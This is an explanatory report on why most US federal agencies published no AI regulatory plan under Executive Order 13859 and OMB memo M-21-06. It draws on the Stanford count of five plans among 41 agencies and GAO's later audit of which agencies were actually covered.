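# The finding that most US agencies never filed the AI regulatory plans required by Executive Order 13859

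## What agencies were told to file, 2019 to May 2021

In December 2022, three researchers at Stanford University reported that only 5 of 41 US federal agencies had published the plan for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) required under a 2019 executive order. They described the plan from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) as exemplary.

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13859 on 11 February 2019. An executive order is a written instruction from the President to executive branch departments and agencies. It rests on powers the President already holds under the Constitution or laws passed by Congress, and it binds the officials who answer to the President. This one placed no duties on private companies. Section 10, a standard closing clause, rules out any right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the government, so outsiders, such as a campaign group that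 wanted to see an agency's plan, could not use the order to sue. Pressure on a slow agency had to come from the White House, Congress or the press.

Executive Order 13859, the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), launched the American AI Initiative, a programme meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. Most of the order is about research money, data, computing power and training. Section 6 deals with regulation, starting from the concern that rules may hinder AI. One of the order's stated objectives is to "reduce barriers to the use of AI technologies" while protecting civil liberties, privacy and national security. The order does not tell any agency to write a new rule for AI companies.

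### Section 6 and its deadlines

Section 6 of the order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that instructs agencies on budgets and regulation, 180 days to send every agency a memorandum on how to approach AI in the private sector. OMB had to release a draft for public comment before finishing it. Within 180 days of the memorandum, "implementing agencies that also have regulatory authorities" had to review their powers over AI and "submit to OMB plans to achieve consistency with the memorandum". Section 6(c) states this duty in a single sentence, which does not mention publishing the plans.

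The second deadline depended on the first, so a late memorandum meant late plans. The 180 days for the memorandum ran out on 10 August 2019. Had OMB met that date, the plans would have fallen due on 6 February 2020. (The same section gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to write a separate plan on technical standards. The institute dated its plan 9 August 2019, with one day to spare.)

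OMB released its draft in January 2020, five months after the final version was due. The public could comment from 13 January to 13 March, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. OMB issued the final memorandum, M-21-06, on 17 November 2020, eight months after the comment period closed and two weeks after the election that Trump lost.

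The memorandum was 15 months and one week late, counting from 10 August 2019. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, the revised version of the Stanford study, put the delay at about 16 months, which is slightly high. Another figure in circulation, nearly 21 months, comes from FedScoop, a news site on government technology. It is counted from when Trump signed the order, so it includes the 180 days that OMB was allowed.

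The 180th day after 17 November 2020 was a Sunday, and OMB set the deadline for the next day, Monday, 17 May 2021. By then Joe Biden had been president for almost four months. Russell Vought, the OMB director who had signed M-21-06, had left with Trump, and the agencies had new leaders who had not helped write the guidance. The order remained in effect under Biden, and GAO was still auditing agencies' compliance with it in 2023.

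### What M-21-06 asked of regulators

OMB's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (memorandum M-21-06, 2020) covers AI "developed and deployed outside of the Federal government" and expressly excludes the government's own use of AI. A regulator would consult it when deciding how to treat a company's diagnostic software, but not when setting up a chatbot for its own staff. OMB also limited its focus to "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn to do specialised tasks.

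OMB generally discouraged new rules. It told agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth" and warned them against a precautionary approach that would hold AI to an "impossibly high standard". It asked them to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace, so a medical program that made some errors might still be acceptable if the existing method made more. Agencies should consider a new regulation only after deciding that federal regulation was necessary. Where regulation was unnecessary, OMB suggested alternatives such as guidance for a particular industry, pilot programmes with waivers from existing rules, and voluntary standards. It acknowledged that narrowly tailored rules, based on evidence about specific risks, could help American companies compete.

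Ten principles follow in the memorandum. In brief, they ask agencies to:

1. promote reliable AI that the public can trust;
2. let the public take part in rulemaking;
3. rely on good scientific evidence, and be open about an application's strengths and weaknesses;
4. judge which risks are acceptable, without trying to remove every one;
5. weigh benefits against costs, including the cost of not using AI;
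6. stay flexible, by regulating performance in preference to technical design;
7. consider whether an application adds to discrimination or reduces it;
8. consider when people should be told about the use of AI;
9. attend to safety and security, including hostile use;
10. coordinate with other agencies.

Little of this was specific to AI. OMB presented the principles as reflecting longstanding regulatory practice, and much of the material on costs and risks draws on a 1993 executive order. The content does affect how to interpret a missing plan, because an agency could follow M-21-06 by writing that it had decided its existing rules were enough. Each plan was a review of the agency's regulatory powers and intentions, and filing one did not commit the agency to regulate anything.

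### The five questions in the template

An appendix to M-21-06 contains a two-page template for what this report calls the agency AI plan. The template has five headings, each followed by a blank table. The table below shows each heading with sample answers from a fictional regulator, the Federal Elevator Safety Board, whose statute and answers are also invented.

| Heading | What the agency had to list | Invented answer |
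|---|---|---|
| 1. Statutory authorities | Laws that direct or authorise it to regulate AI specifically | The Elevator Modernization Act lets the board set rules for self-learning control software. |
| 2. Collections of AI-related information | OMB-approved forms and surveys that gather information about private-sector AI, with any limits on sharing the results | A yearly survey asks manufacturers which elevators use machine learning. The board must keep trade secrets confidential. |
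| 3. AI use case priorities | AI applications within its regulatory powers | Software that predicts cable wear from vibration readings. |
| 4. AI regulatory barriers | Existing rules or processes that hold back AI | A rule demands a monthly inspection in person, even where sensors check the cable all day. |
| 5. Planned regulatory actions | Actions it plans or is considering, and how they reflect M-21-06 | After a one-year pilot, the board may accept sensor data in place of every second inspection. |

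The wording of the headings left agencies much room for interpretation. Question 1 covers statutes that allow regulation "specifically" of AI, but few regulators get their powers that way. A vehicle safety agency, for example, would more likely have a broad power over vehicles, which applies to AI only because carmakers have put AI into cars. On a strict reading, such an agency could answer "none" to question 1 and still have plenty to report under question 3, which covers AI applications that fall within its powers generally. An empty first table is therefore weak evidence that an agency has no power over AI.

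Questions 3 and 4 were harder to answer because the answers had to be "informed by stakeholder engagement", which meant agencies had to consult companies and others affected by the rules before answering.

Question 5 of the template, which covered planned regulatory actions, was the closest to a plan in the ordinary sense, but it was also the least compulsory. In the body of the memorandum, OMB says that agencies "must" identify their statutes and information collections and "must" report what they had learned from stakeholders about barriers and priorities, but it only "requests" that they list planned regulatory actions. An agency could therefore meet every firm requirement without disclosing what it intended to do next.

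### Sending a plan and posting it

Agencies had to email their plans to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that reviews federal regulations. They also had to post the plans on their own websites, either on the page for guidance documents or on one reachable from it. OMB wrote in the memorandum that the purpose of posting was to inform the public of what each agency was doing and planned to do.

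Executive Order 13859 required agencies only to send their plans to OMB. OMB's draft memorandum of January 2020, which already had the same five headings, also asked only that agencies send their plans to an OMB address. The final version, in November, added the requirement to post the plans online. An agency that emailed its plan in May 2021 without posting it online would have complied with the order but not with OMB's memorandum.

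Accounts of the episode often confuse the requirement to file a plan with the requirement to publish it. For example, Winters (2022) says the order itself instructed regulators to publish their plans, in *Two key AI transparency measures from Executive Orders remain largely unfulfilled*, an early report on the missing plans published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group. The order did not require publication, so an agency that failed to post its plan had not necessarily breached the order and may still have filed the plan.

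### Two similar documents

The agency AI plan is also easy to confuse with two other documents that federal agencies produce about AI. Both concern the government's own use of AI, which M-21-06 does not cover.

Agencies must also keep an AI use case inventory, a list of the ways they use AI or plan to. Trump created this requirement in a second order, Executive Order 13960, on 3 December 2020, 16 days after M-21-06 came out. If a benefits office uses software to spot fraudulent claims, for example, that use belongs in its inventory. Agencies must update the list every year and make it public as far as the law allows. The order exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the independent regulatory agencies, a group of 19 bodies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, that are partly insulated from presidential control. M-21-06, however, is explicitly addressed to the independent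 agencies. The second order, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (White House, 2020), also requires agencies to follow up their inventories with "plans either to achieve consistency with this order" or to retire the systems that don't comply. These plans cover an agency's own software and are separate from the regulatory plans required under Executive Order 13859.

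The other document, the compliance plan, came later and sets out how an agency will govern its own use of AI. It goes back to the AI in Government Act, which became law on 27 December 2020. A House version of the bill, in the Congressional Record (2020), requires each agency to submit and post "a plan to achieve consistency with the memorandum", almost the same wording as in Executive Order 13859. But the bill refers to a different memorandum from the order's, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), which OMB did not issue until 2024.

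Its replacement, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, was signed by Russell Vought, who was again OMB director. It requires agencies to write a new compliance plan every two years until 2036. A footnote refers agencies to M-21-06 for guidance on regulating AI outside government, so the older memorandum was still OMB's guidance on that subject in April 2025. The compliance plans are separate from the regulatory plans due in 2021, so finding one on an agency's website doesn't show that the agency wrote the earlier plan.

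### Which agencies owed a plan

M-21-06 went to the heads of all executive departments and agencies, but only implementing agencies that had regulatory authorities had to file a plan.

Section 3 of Executive Order 13859 describes implementing agencies as those that conduct basic AI research, develop and deploy AI, provide educational grants, "and regulate and provide guidance for applications of AI technologies". Despite the "and", the drafters cannot have meant that an agency had to do all of these things to qualify. Later sections separately single out implementing agencies "that also" fund research, give educational grants, or have regulatory authorities, and those words would be redundant if every implementing agency did everything on the list.

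Under section 3, the co-chairs of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence determine which agencies are implementing agencies. The committee is part of the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across government. An agency therefore could not tell from section 3 alone whether the co-chairs had chosen it.

Neither the order nor M-21-06 lists the agencies this requirement covers. OMB repeated the order's phrase "implementing agencies with regulatory authorities". Neither document defines "regulatory authorities", and the wording of question 1 shows that it is unclear when a general power counts as a power over AI. Lawrence and colleagues identified the missing list as a critical omission, since neither "implementing agencies" nor "regulatory authorities" is self-explanatory.

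OMB also did not tell agencies what to do if they believed they were exempt. The later rules for compliance plans require an agency that does not use AI and does not expect to use it to post a written statement saying so. M-21-06 has no equivalent, so an agency with nothing to file could properly stay silent, and outsiders could not tell this from a missed deadline. The White House had selected which agencies were covered, but GAO established in 2023 that it had not told them.

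## Counting the published plans, 2022

On 26 January 2022, eight months after the deadline, Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) could name only four agencies that had posted an AI plan: the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the Department of Energy, HHS and the Department of Veterans Affairs. He described Energy's plan as empty and said USAID's had no relevant content.

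EPIC had also requested the plans from OMB under the Freedom of Information Act, but OMB had not produced them. The request was a more direct test than a web search, because agencies had to submit their plans to OMB whether or not they posted them. The result was still inconclusive, because OMB may have received very few plans, or it may have received many and been slow to release them.

Winters did not estimate how many agencies should have filed, so the four plans could not be turned into a compliance rate. Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho calculated one that autumn. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published the first version of their study, *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America’s AI Strategy*, on 20 December 2022. In the revised 2023 version, they explain in detail how they made the count.

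### How the researchers arrived at 41 agencies

The researchers first looked for the official list of implementing agencies and found that the Select Committee had not published one. They asked a member of the committee which agencies were on it and got no answer. So they made their own list of agencies likely to have regulatory powers:

- the 15 executive departments, from Agriculture to Veterans Affairs;
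- six other bodies whose heads had cabinet rank: the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Small Business Administration, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the Office of the US Trade Representative, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and OMB;
- the 19 independent regulatory agencies;
- USAID.

They left out three other cabinet-level posts or bodies (the White House chief of staff, the ambassador to the United Nations and the Council of Economic Advisers) because these have no power to make rules.

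Some agencies are odd choices for the list. It includes OMB, which would have had to submit a plan to itself, and counts it as having failed to publish one. Lawrence and colleagues added USAID because it was the only agency represented at the National Security Council not already on the list. That reason has little to do with regulating AI, yet USAID's plan was one of the few they found. They acknowledge that the list may include too many agencies or too few, and GAO's audit the following year gave outsiders a way to check it.

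### Where they looked

For each agency, the researchers tried four searches:

1. They went to the agency's guidance page, the place OMB had specified, and searched for "response artificial intelligence OMB M-21-06".
2. They put the same words into Google with the agency's name, then tried its acronym if the full name found nothing.
3. They used the search engine on the agency's own website, adding quotation marks if it returned an implausible number of results, such as 10,000.
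4. They searched the publications library on AI.gov, the website of the National AI Initiative, and looked at every document the agency had there.

An agency counted as having published a plan if any of the four searches found one. The cut-off was 23 November 2022, 18 months after the deadline.

The researchers kept the searches simple to imitate a member of the public looking for a plan. This is a reasonable test of openness, since a plan that takes hours to find does little to inform anyone, but "not published" could include a plan posted under an unexpected title. EPIC's earlier count is a partial check on the method. The Stanford searches found all four plans that Winters had named, and one more.

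### Five plans out of 41

The additional plan came from the EPA. Either the agency posted it after January or EPIC had missed it. That made five agencies with a published plan (12 percent) and 36 without one (88 percent).

Three of the 15 departments had posted plans, as had USAID and one of the six other cabinet-level bodies. None of the 19 independent regulatory agencies had posted one, and they accounted for more than half of the 36 missing plans. These agencies included the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

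Lawrence and colleagues singled out four departments with no published plan: Transportation, Commerce, Homeland Security, and Housing and Urban Development. Transportation is the clearest case because it includes the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets safety standards for motor vehicles. The department would have trouble arguing that private-sector AI did not concern it.

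Three of the 36 agencies had published related documents. Homeland Security's science and technology branch had a strategic plan for AI, the State Department had a data strategy, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had released a draft AI strategy in June 2022. The researchers did not count these documents because they gave much less detail about regulation than M-21-06 required. Counting them would have raised the total to eight of 41, or 20 percent, so excluding them had little effect on the result.

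The researchers relied on public material and warned that they could have missed undisclosed agency work. The 88 percent figure for agency AI plans therefore measures publication, not how many agencies sent a plan to OMB.

The study's wording sometimes blurs the difference between submitting a plan and publishing one. Stanford HAI wrote in its summary that 88 percent of the agencies examined "have failed to provide AI plans", which could mean either. In the introduction to the 2023 version, Lawrence and colleagues write that about 88 percent of the agencies likely to be covered had failed to "submit" plans. They had no evidence about submission, and they correctly label their results table as a count of publication.

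### What the five plans contained

The next table shows what each agency entered under the five headings of OMB's template, based on the summaries by Lawrence and colleagues.

| Heading | Energy | USAID | EPA | Veterans Affairs | HHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory authorities | None | None | None | None | 11 |
| Information collections | None | None | None | None | 32 |
| AI use case priorities | None | None | None within its regulatory powers | 14 | 12 |
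| Regulatory barriers | None | None | None | 3 | 10 |
| Planned regulatory actions | None | None | None | None | 4 |

The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section. Lawrence and colleagues wrote that the five plans cast doubt on whether all the agencies had seriously tried to identify their powers, and they gave Energy's as their first example. "None" could have been a lazy answer, but it could also have been an honest one. The template asked about laws that authorise regulation of AI specifically, and two of the main energy regulators, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, were separate entries on the list of 41. Energy listed 45 examples of its own AI use in its use case inventory, but M-21-06 did not cover an agency's own systems.

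USAID also had nothing to report under any heading, but Lawrence and colleagues are kinder about its plan, saying that publishing it showed "a commitment to transparency". Their summaries offer no clear reason for giving USAID credit for a blank plan but not Energy.

The EPA found no private-sector uses of AI within its regulatory powers, but mentioned a handful that could help it achieve its own goals. It also said it had begun work on AI strategies, starting with matters such as technical architecture and leaving broader principles for later.

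Veterans Affairs reported no authority to regulate AI, but it listed 14 priority uses. These included finding risk factors for disease or suicide, and sorting incoming medical evidence such as images and lab results. The department runs a large hospital system and decides claims for benefits, so these examples look more like tools for its own staff than products it might regulate. If so, part of its plan was outside the scope of M-21-06. The three barriers the department reported were all privacy laws: the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which protects medical records; the Electronic Communications Privacy Act; and the Privacy Act of 1974.

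### The HHS plan

HHS was the only one of the five to make an entry under every heading. It had more to write about than most agencies because it includes the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices can go on sale.

HHS identified 11 laws that let it regulate uses of AI. It included two that it said do not mention AI directly but might give it indirect authority through their provisions on health data or health technology.

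OMB had approved 30 of the 32 information collections under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which generally requires agencies to get clearance before asking the public a standard set of questions. The other two were exempt as "general requests".

Seven of the 12 priority uses were private-sector applications that HHS had power to regulate, including an algorithm for treating wrist fractures. Another four were opportunities to influence what companies develop, for example by creating or improving datasets. The last was an internal tool for predicting which adults are at risk of maltreatment. HHS thought the private sector could adopt it.

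HHS listed ten barriers, including data silos (records kept in separate systems that do not share them), intellectual property, and concerns about HIPAA and data sharing. OMB had asked about regulatory barriers, which HHS evidently interpreted broadly enough to include data silos, though these are not regulations.

One of the four planned actions concerned clinical holds on medical devices. A clinical hold is an order that delays or stops a clinical trial. It can apply to devices with or without AI, so this action would have affected AI companies as part of the ordinary regulation of medicine.

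Lawrence and colleagues think that HHS could answer at such length because it had already done much of the work. It had an AI strategy and a guide to trustworthy AI, and the FDA had an action plan for medical software that uses machine learning. The numbers in the table show how much HHS reported. The researchers did not investigate whether HHS later took the four actions or removed any of the ten barriers.

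### Why "only HHS filed" is wrong

Five agencies had published plans by November 2022, but the finding is sometimes wrongly shortened to the claim that HHS was the only agency to file one. The claim is also about filing, which nobody outside government could have checked at the time, since neither EPIC nor the Stanford researchers had seen what OMB received.

HHS published the only plan with entries under all five headings. Veterans Affairs had listed uses and barriers, but HHS was the only one of the five agencies to identify a law that gave it power over AI, a relevant collection of information or a planned regulatory action.

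The finding that only one of 41 agencies published a detailed plan is weaker evidence of failure to comply than the finding that only five published any plan. M-21-06 set no minimum number of entries, and an agency with few powers over private companies could meet its requirements with a short plan.

### Other percentages from the same study

Two other headline figures in the Stanford study are easy to confuse with the 88 percent. One is that 76 percent of agencies had not published the AI use case inventory that Executive Order 13960 requires. The researchers searched for inventories from 220 agencies, counting sub-agencies separately, and found none for 168. The 220 exclude the exempt independent regulatory agencies, which make up almost half of the 41 agencies in the 88 percent count.

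The 76 percent figure is also harder to interpret because some of the 220 agencies may have had no AI to list. The researchers therefore looked separately at 49 agencies and sub-agencies that earlier research had found to be using or considering AI, and 23 of them (47 percent) had no published inventory.

The 2023 version lists eight agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Education, that posted an inventory or an explanation after the white paper came out. It has no similar update for the agency AI plans, so the count of five is current only as of November 2022.

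The other headline figure is that the researchers could verify fewer than 40 percent of 45 legal requirements as implemented. These requirements were individual duties in three laws, and most of the duties fell on the White House or on particular agencies. Producing agency AI plans was one of the 45.

Readers who look up this figure in the 2023 version should be careful with its summary table, where the headings "implemented" and "not implemented" are the wrong way round. The table gives 39 percent of the duties in Executive Order 13859 as not implemented and 4 percent as implemented, whereas the detailed tables in the appendix show the reverse. The appendix gives these counts:

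| Law | Implemented | Not known | Not implemented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13859 | 9 | 13 | 1 | 23 |
| Executive Order 13960 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 16 |
| AI in Government Act | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| All three | 12 | 26 | 7 | 45 |

Another small error in the text of the 2023 version is its count of 11 implemented requirements out of 45, "or roughly 27 percent". The appendix lists 12, which is 27 percent of 45. "Fewer than 40 percent" is true but imprecise. The researchers could not determine the status of 26 requirements, the largest group, so the figures don't show that the government ignored more than 60 percent of its duties.

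The researchers marked only one duty in Executive Order 13859 as not implemented, the agency AI plans required by section 6(c). They used this label for a duty with a deadline if no public information confirmed that the government had met it on time. They used "not known" where there was no public reporting, often because the law did not require any. Since section 6(c) does not mention publication, "not known" would have been defensible.

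## The government audit and the question of who was covered, 2023 to 2024

GAO could check things that outsiders could not, because its auditors could ask agencies for documents and meet their officials. They began work in April 2022, before the Stanford study came out, and published their report in December 2023. They covered 23 of the 24 large agencies subject to the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990, a law on financial management. They left out the Defense Department because GAO had recently issued other reports on that department's AI.

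Most of the audit concerns the government's own AI, and only a few pages cover the agency AI plan. GAO described the duty as reviewing an agency's powers over AI and submitting a plan to OMB, without mentioning publication. An agency passed if it gave the auditors evidence that it had met the requirement. The Stanford researchers had checked whether plans were published, so the two studies' findings on the same agency could differ and both be correct.

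### From 23 agencies to six

OSTP, the White House science office, told GAO that it had designated 14 of the 23 as implementing agencies. GAO named them in a footnote, which gave outsiders at least part of the list that Lawrence and colleagues had failed to find.

But 16 of the 23 told GAO they had no regulatory authority over AI, which meant they owed no plan. Eight of those 16 were among the 14 agencies that OSTP had designated, which leaves six that owed a plan.

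| | Reported authority over AI | Reported no authority over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Designated by OSTP (14) | Agriculture, HHS, Homeland Security, Interior, Justice, Transportation | Commerce, Education, Energy, State, Treasury, Veterans Affairs, NASA, National Science Foundation |
| Not designated (8) | None | Housing and Urban Development, Labor, EPA, General Services Administration, Office of Personnel Management, Small Business Administration, Social Security Administration, USAID |

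The 23rd agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was not on OSTP's list, and GAO marked the plan as not applicable to it.

Four of the five agencies whose plans the Stanford researchers had found (Energy, Veterans Affairs, EPA and USAID) are in the right-hand column, so by their own account they had posted plans they were not required to file. All four had reported no statutory authorities in those plans. That is consistent with their answer to GAO and makes it more likely that Energy left its plan blank in good faith.

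### The four agencies without a plan

As of September 2023, GAO found that HHS and Justice had developed a plan, and that the other four agencies had not. Each of the four gave a reason:

- Agriculture said its AI work was largely internal and took place in a research setting.
- Homeland Security had set up a working group but gave no date for finishing.
- Interior cited limited resources.
- Transportation said its plan was undergoing review by other agencies, and also gave no date.

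GAO recommended that each of them review its powers over AI and send OMB a plan. All four agreed.

Agriculture's reason does not settle whether it was covered, because M-21-06 does not apply to an agency's own use of AI. Interior seems to have made the same mistake, since it promised in its reply to GAO to identify the authorities "most relevant to the agency's implementation and usage of AI". Even GAO blurred the difference when it described its methods, grouping the agency AI plan with the requirements on how agencies manage "their own use of AI".

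### How Justice passed the audit

The Stanford researchers found no published plan from the Justice Department, but the department later had a plan to show GAO. GAO does not describe that plan or give its date. The simplest explanation is that Justice sent it to OMB without posting it, which would have satisfied Executive Order 13859 but not M-21-06. Justice may instead have posted the plan after the researchers stopped searching in November 2022, ten months before GAO's cut-off, or the plan may have been online somewhere their searches did not reach.

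GAO's text and summary table differ on which other agencies met the requirement. In the table, GAO also marks Energy and USAID as having fully met it, but in a note it lists both among the agencies with no authority over AI. In the text, GAO refers to "six of the eight agencies", although it had just said that six agencies had authority.

A late edit probably explains this. USAID wrote to GAO on 8 November 2023 to say that it was not a regulatory authority for AI, and GAO changed its report in response. If the draft counted Energy and USAID as regulators, it would have had eight agencies, four with plans and four without. In the published report, GAO counted six agencies with authority, two of which had plans. The number of missing plans is four in either version, and GAO's recommendations went to the same four agencies.

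### Where the 36 missing plans went

GAO audited 18 of the 41 agencies on the Stanford list. Together, the two studies make it possible to group the 36 agencies without a published plan by what is known about whether they were required to file one.

| Group | Agencies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reported authority over AI but had no plan in September 2023 | Agriculture, Homeland Security, Interior, Transportation | 4 |
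| Had a plan that the Stanford searches did not find | Justice | 1 |
| Told GAO they had no authority over AI | Commerce, Education, Housing and Urban Development, Labor, State, Treasury, Small Business Administration | 7 |
| Independent regulatory agencies | All 19, of which GAO audited only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 19 |
| Other agencies outside the audit | Defense, Office of the Director of National Intelligence, US Trade Representative, OSTP, OMB | 5 |

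Only the first four are confirmed cases of an agency that was required to write a plan and had not done so. The main question about the 24 in the last two rows is whether they were required to write one, and GAO's audit does not establish this for most of them.

The share of agencies that failed therefore depends on which agencies are counted and on what counts as failure.

| Measure | Agencies without a plan | Share | Date |
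|---|---|---|---|
| No plan found online, all agencies on the Stanford list | 36 of 41 | 88% | November 2022 |
| The same, leaving out independent regulatory agencies | 17 of 22 | 77% | November 2022 |
| No plan found online, only the six agencies GAO treated as covered | 5 of 6 | 83% | November 2022 |
| No plan developed, the same six agencies | 4 of 6 | 67% | September 2023 |

The first three measures concern whether a plan was published, and the fourth concerns whether one existed. The main objection to the Stanford figure is that the researchers counted too many agencies. The third measure addresses this by counting only the six agencies that GAO treated as covered, and the result hardly changes. HHS was the only one of the six with a plan that the public could find, but with so few agencies, a single plan changes the share by 17 percentage points.

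The count of six may also be too low. GAO asked OSTP about the 23 agencies in its audit and does not report whether OSTP had designated any others. The Defense Department, for example, could have been an implementing agency without being counted.

### Was "no authority over AI" believable?

The figure of four out of six depends on what 16 agencies reported about themselves, and GAO does not describe checking their answers against the laws they administer. The officials it met included staff from the offices of chief information officers and chief financial officers. Those offices manage computer systems and budgets, so their staff are not the obvious people to ask whether a department has legal power over private companies' AI.

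Commerce's answer is the hardest to accept, because its Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, already regulated a specific kind of AI software when OMB issued M-21-06. In January 2020, ten months before the memo, the bureau began requiring a licence to export certain software for training neural networks to analyse geospatial images.

Treasury has a better case. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is part of the department, but federal law also lists it as an independent regulatory agency. Treasury could reasonably have left the office to respond separately. The department also has other regulatory powers, including over money laundering, but those rules apply to a bank whether or not it uses AI to spot suspicious payments. Treasury could argue that this is a power over banks that covers AI only incidentally.

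The Labor Department also has broad powers, notably over workplace safety, which would cover an injury caused by a warehouse robot. But OSTP had not designated Labor as an implementing agency, so the department did not have to file a plan even if its answer to GAO was wrong.

The agencies do not seem to have applied the same test. Transportation, whose powers over vehicles are also general, told GAO that it had authority over AI. Without a definition from OMB, a department with broad powers could answer yes or no in good faith. Doubts about the agencies' answers tend to make the record look worse, because adding Commerce and Treasury to the six would leave six of eight agencies, or 75 percent, without a plan.

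### Whether the duty reached the independent agencies

The argument for counting the 19 independent regulatory agencies is that OMB explicitly addressed M-21-06 to them. They were therefore supposed to follow the guidance when regulating AI, but an agency had to file a plan only if the co-chairs had designated it. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, could be expected to weigh the ten principles in its work without being required to file a plan.

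OSTP officials told GAO that the implementing agencies were those with a representative on the Select Committee on AI, which makes it doubtful that the independent agencies were covered. Under that rule, an independent agency had to file a plan only if it had a seat on the committee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the only independent agency in GAO's audit, had not been designated, although it clearly regulates private companies. GAO did not examine the other 18 independent agencies, so their status is unconfirmed. It is therefore hard to justify counting all 19 as having failed to file.

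### OSTP's refusal to circulate a list

In June 2023, OSTP officials said that the office had not individually notified the 14 agencies that it had designated them, and that if anyone had, there was no record of it. They said that agencies on the Select Committee should have known.

Four agencies, which GAO does not name, were unsure whether they were implementing agencies under the order. One told GAO that it was "likely" one. Another said that it "appears to be" one but that neither OSTP nor OMB had informed it. The other two said they did not know whether OSTP had designated them.

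GAO recommended that OSTP send agencies a list of those required to respond to M-21-06. OSTP's legal counsel rejected the recommendation by email on 9 November 2023, arguing that "implementing agencies" and members of the Select Committee were the same, and that OSTP had told members they were on the committee. Executive Order 13859 also did not require OSTP to tell agencies about their designation.

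GAO accepted the last point but rejected the first. The order does not use membership to determine who must file, so an agency could know it was a member without realising it had to file. GAO also cited its standards for internal control in government, which call for effective communication of such decisions.

GAO and OSTP still disagreed the following summer. On 15 August 2024, the head of GAO sent OSTP's director, Arati Prabhakar, a letter titled *Priority Open Recommendations*, which added the recommendation to the list of those deserving her personal attention. The letter repeats OSTP's argument that the order did not require OSTP to communicate the designations. GAO answered that some agencies had not known they were designated and so were unsure what M-21-06 required of them. As of July, GAO had received no update from OSTP.

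GAO has the stronger practical argument, since sending 14 emails would have taken OSTP almost no effort. But the 14 names would have solved only part of the problem. They include NASA and the National Science Foundation, which reported no regulatory authority over AI. To give agencies the list GAO wanted, someone in the White House would also have had to decide which of the 14 had such authority, a question the agencies had had to judge for themselves.

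### Plans that arrived late

The claim that agencies "never" filed is out of date for at least one of the four that GAO criticised. The Department of Transportation sent its plan to OMB in April 2024, almost three years after the deadline, and gave GAO the evidence in May. GAO marked the recommendation as implemented. It noted that OMB had received the plan but did not mention a public posting.

With that plan counted, three of the six covered agencies had one and three did not. The other three had all promised theirs for December 2024:

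| Agency | Promised date | Last update to GAO | Status on GAO's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 1 December 2024 | March 2024 | Open |
| Interior | 1 December 2024 | May 2024 | Open |
| Homeland Security | 31 December 2024 | June 2024 | Open |

In November 2023, Homeland Security told GAO that it would finish its plan by 31 July 2024, using work already required by Executive Order 14110, President Biden's AI order of October 2023. By June 2024, it had pushed the date back five months.

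GAO's evidence shows only that these three agencies had not filed plans by mid-2024. All three updates came before the promised dates, so the "open" status does not show that the plans never arrived. The status is also weak evidence of what OMB holds, because GAO closes a recommendation only after an agency shows it the documents.

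## What the finding has been used to argue, 2022 to 2026

Lawrence and colleagues begin their 2023 paper by asking whether government can govern AI, and they present the missing plans as evidence that it may struggle to. Most people who have cited the finding since then have used it the same way. EPIC had already used it to make a different argument, about secrecy. GAO's audit suggests a more mundane explanation for the missing plans, which is that many agencies believed they had nothing to report and some were unsure whether the order applied to them.

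### The argument about capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Lawrence and colleagues argue that agencies lack the technical expertise, committed leaders and staff to plan for AI. They cite an estimate that less than 2 percent of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020, while 60 percent went into industry.

They use older research on bureaucracy to explain how such a shortage leads an agency not to file a plan. An agency has many tasks and answers to several overseers, so it may neglect tasks that nobody enforces or that seem far from its main purpose. A department that handles mortgages and rent subsidies could easily give a White House questionnaire about AI low priority.

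Vague instructions made this worse, in their view. An agency that wanted to comply first had to spend time working out whether it was covered, which the White House could have settled centrally. They make three recommendations:

1. Central mandates should state which agencies and sub-agencies must comply, what counts as AI, and how to interpret an agency's silence.
2. If capacity is the problem, Congress should pay for more technical expertise.
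3. Senior officials in the White House and the agencies should take charge, and use the requirements for strategic planning instead of treating them as boxes to tick.

The researchers inferred the shortage largely from the missing documents, which weakens their argument. They did not measure how many AI specialists or lawyers each agency had, or test whether better-staffed agencies were more likely to publish. The Department of Energy fits their explanation poorly, because one of its offices said in 2020 that it had more than 60 AI projects under way, yet the department wrote "None" throughout its plan. Knowing how to build AI also doesn't help much with the template's first question, which is about statutes and needs lawyers to answer it.

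Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge that they have not ruled out other explanations. They also accept that agencies may miss just as many deadlines on other subjects, and they know of few comparable studies. Without such a comparison, the 88 percent figure can't show that government is worse at AI than at anything else.

### The argument about secrecy

Writing for EPIC in January 2022, Winters argued that secrecy about which AI tools agencies use "erodes accountability", and called transparency a necessary starting point. Winters's examples were facial recognition at Customs and Border Protection, an algorithm at Veterans Affairs that estimated COVID-19 risk, and enforcement tools at the Internal Revenue Service and the agency that runs Medicare.

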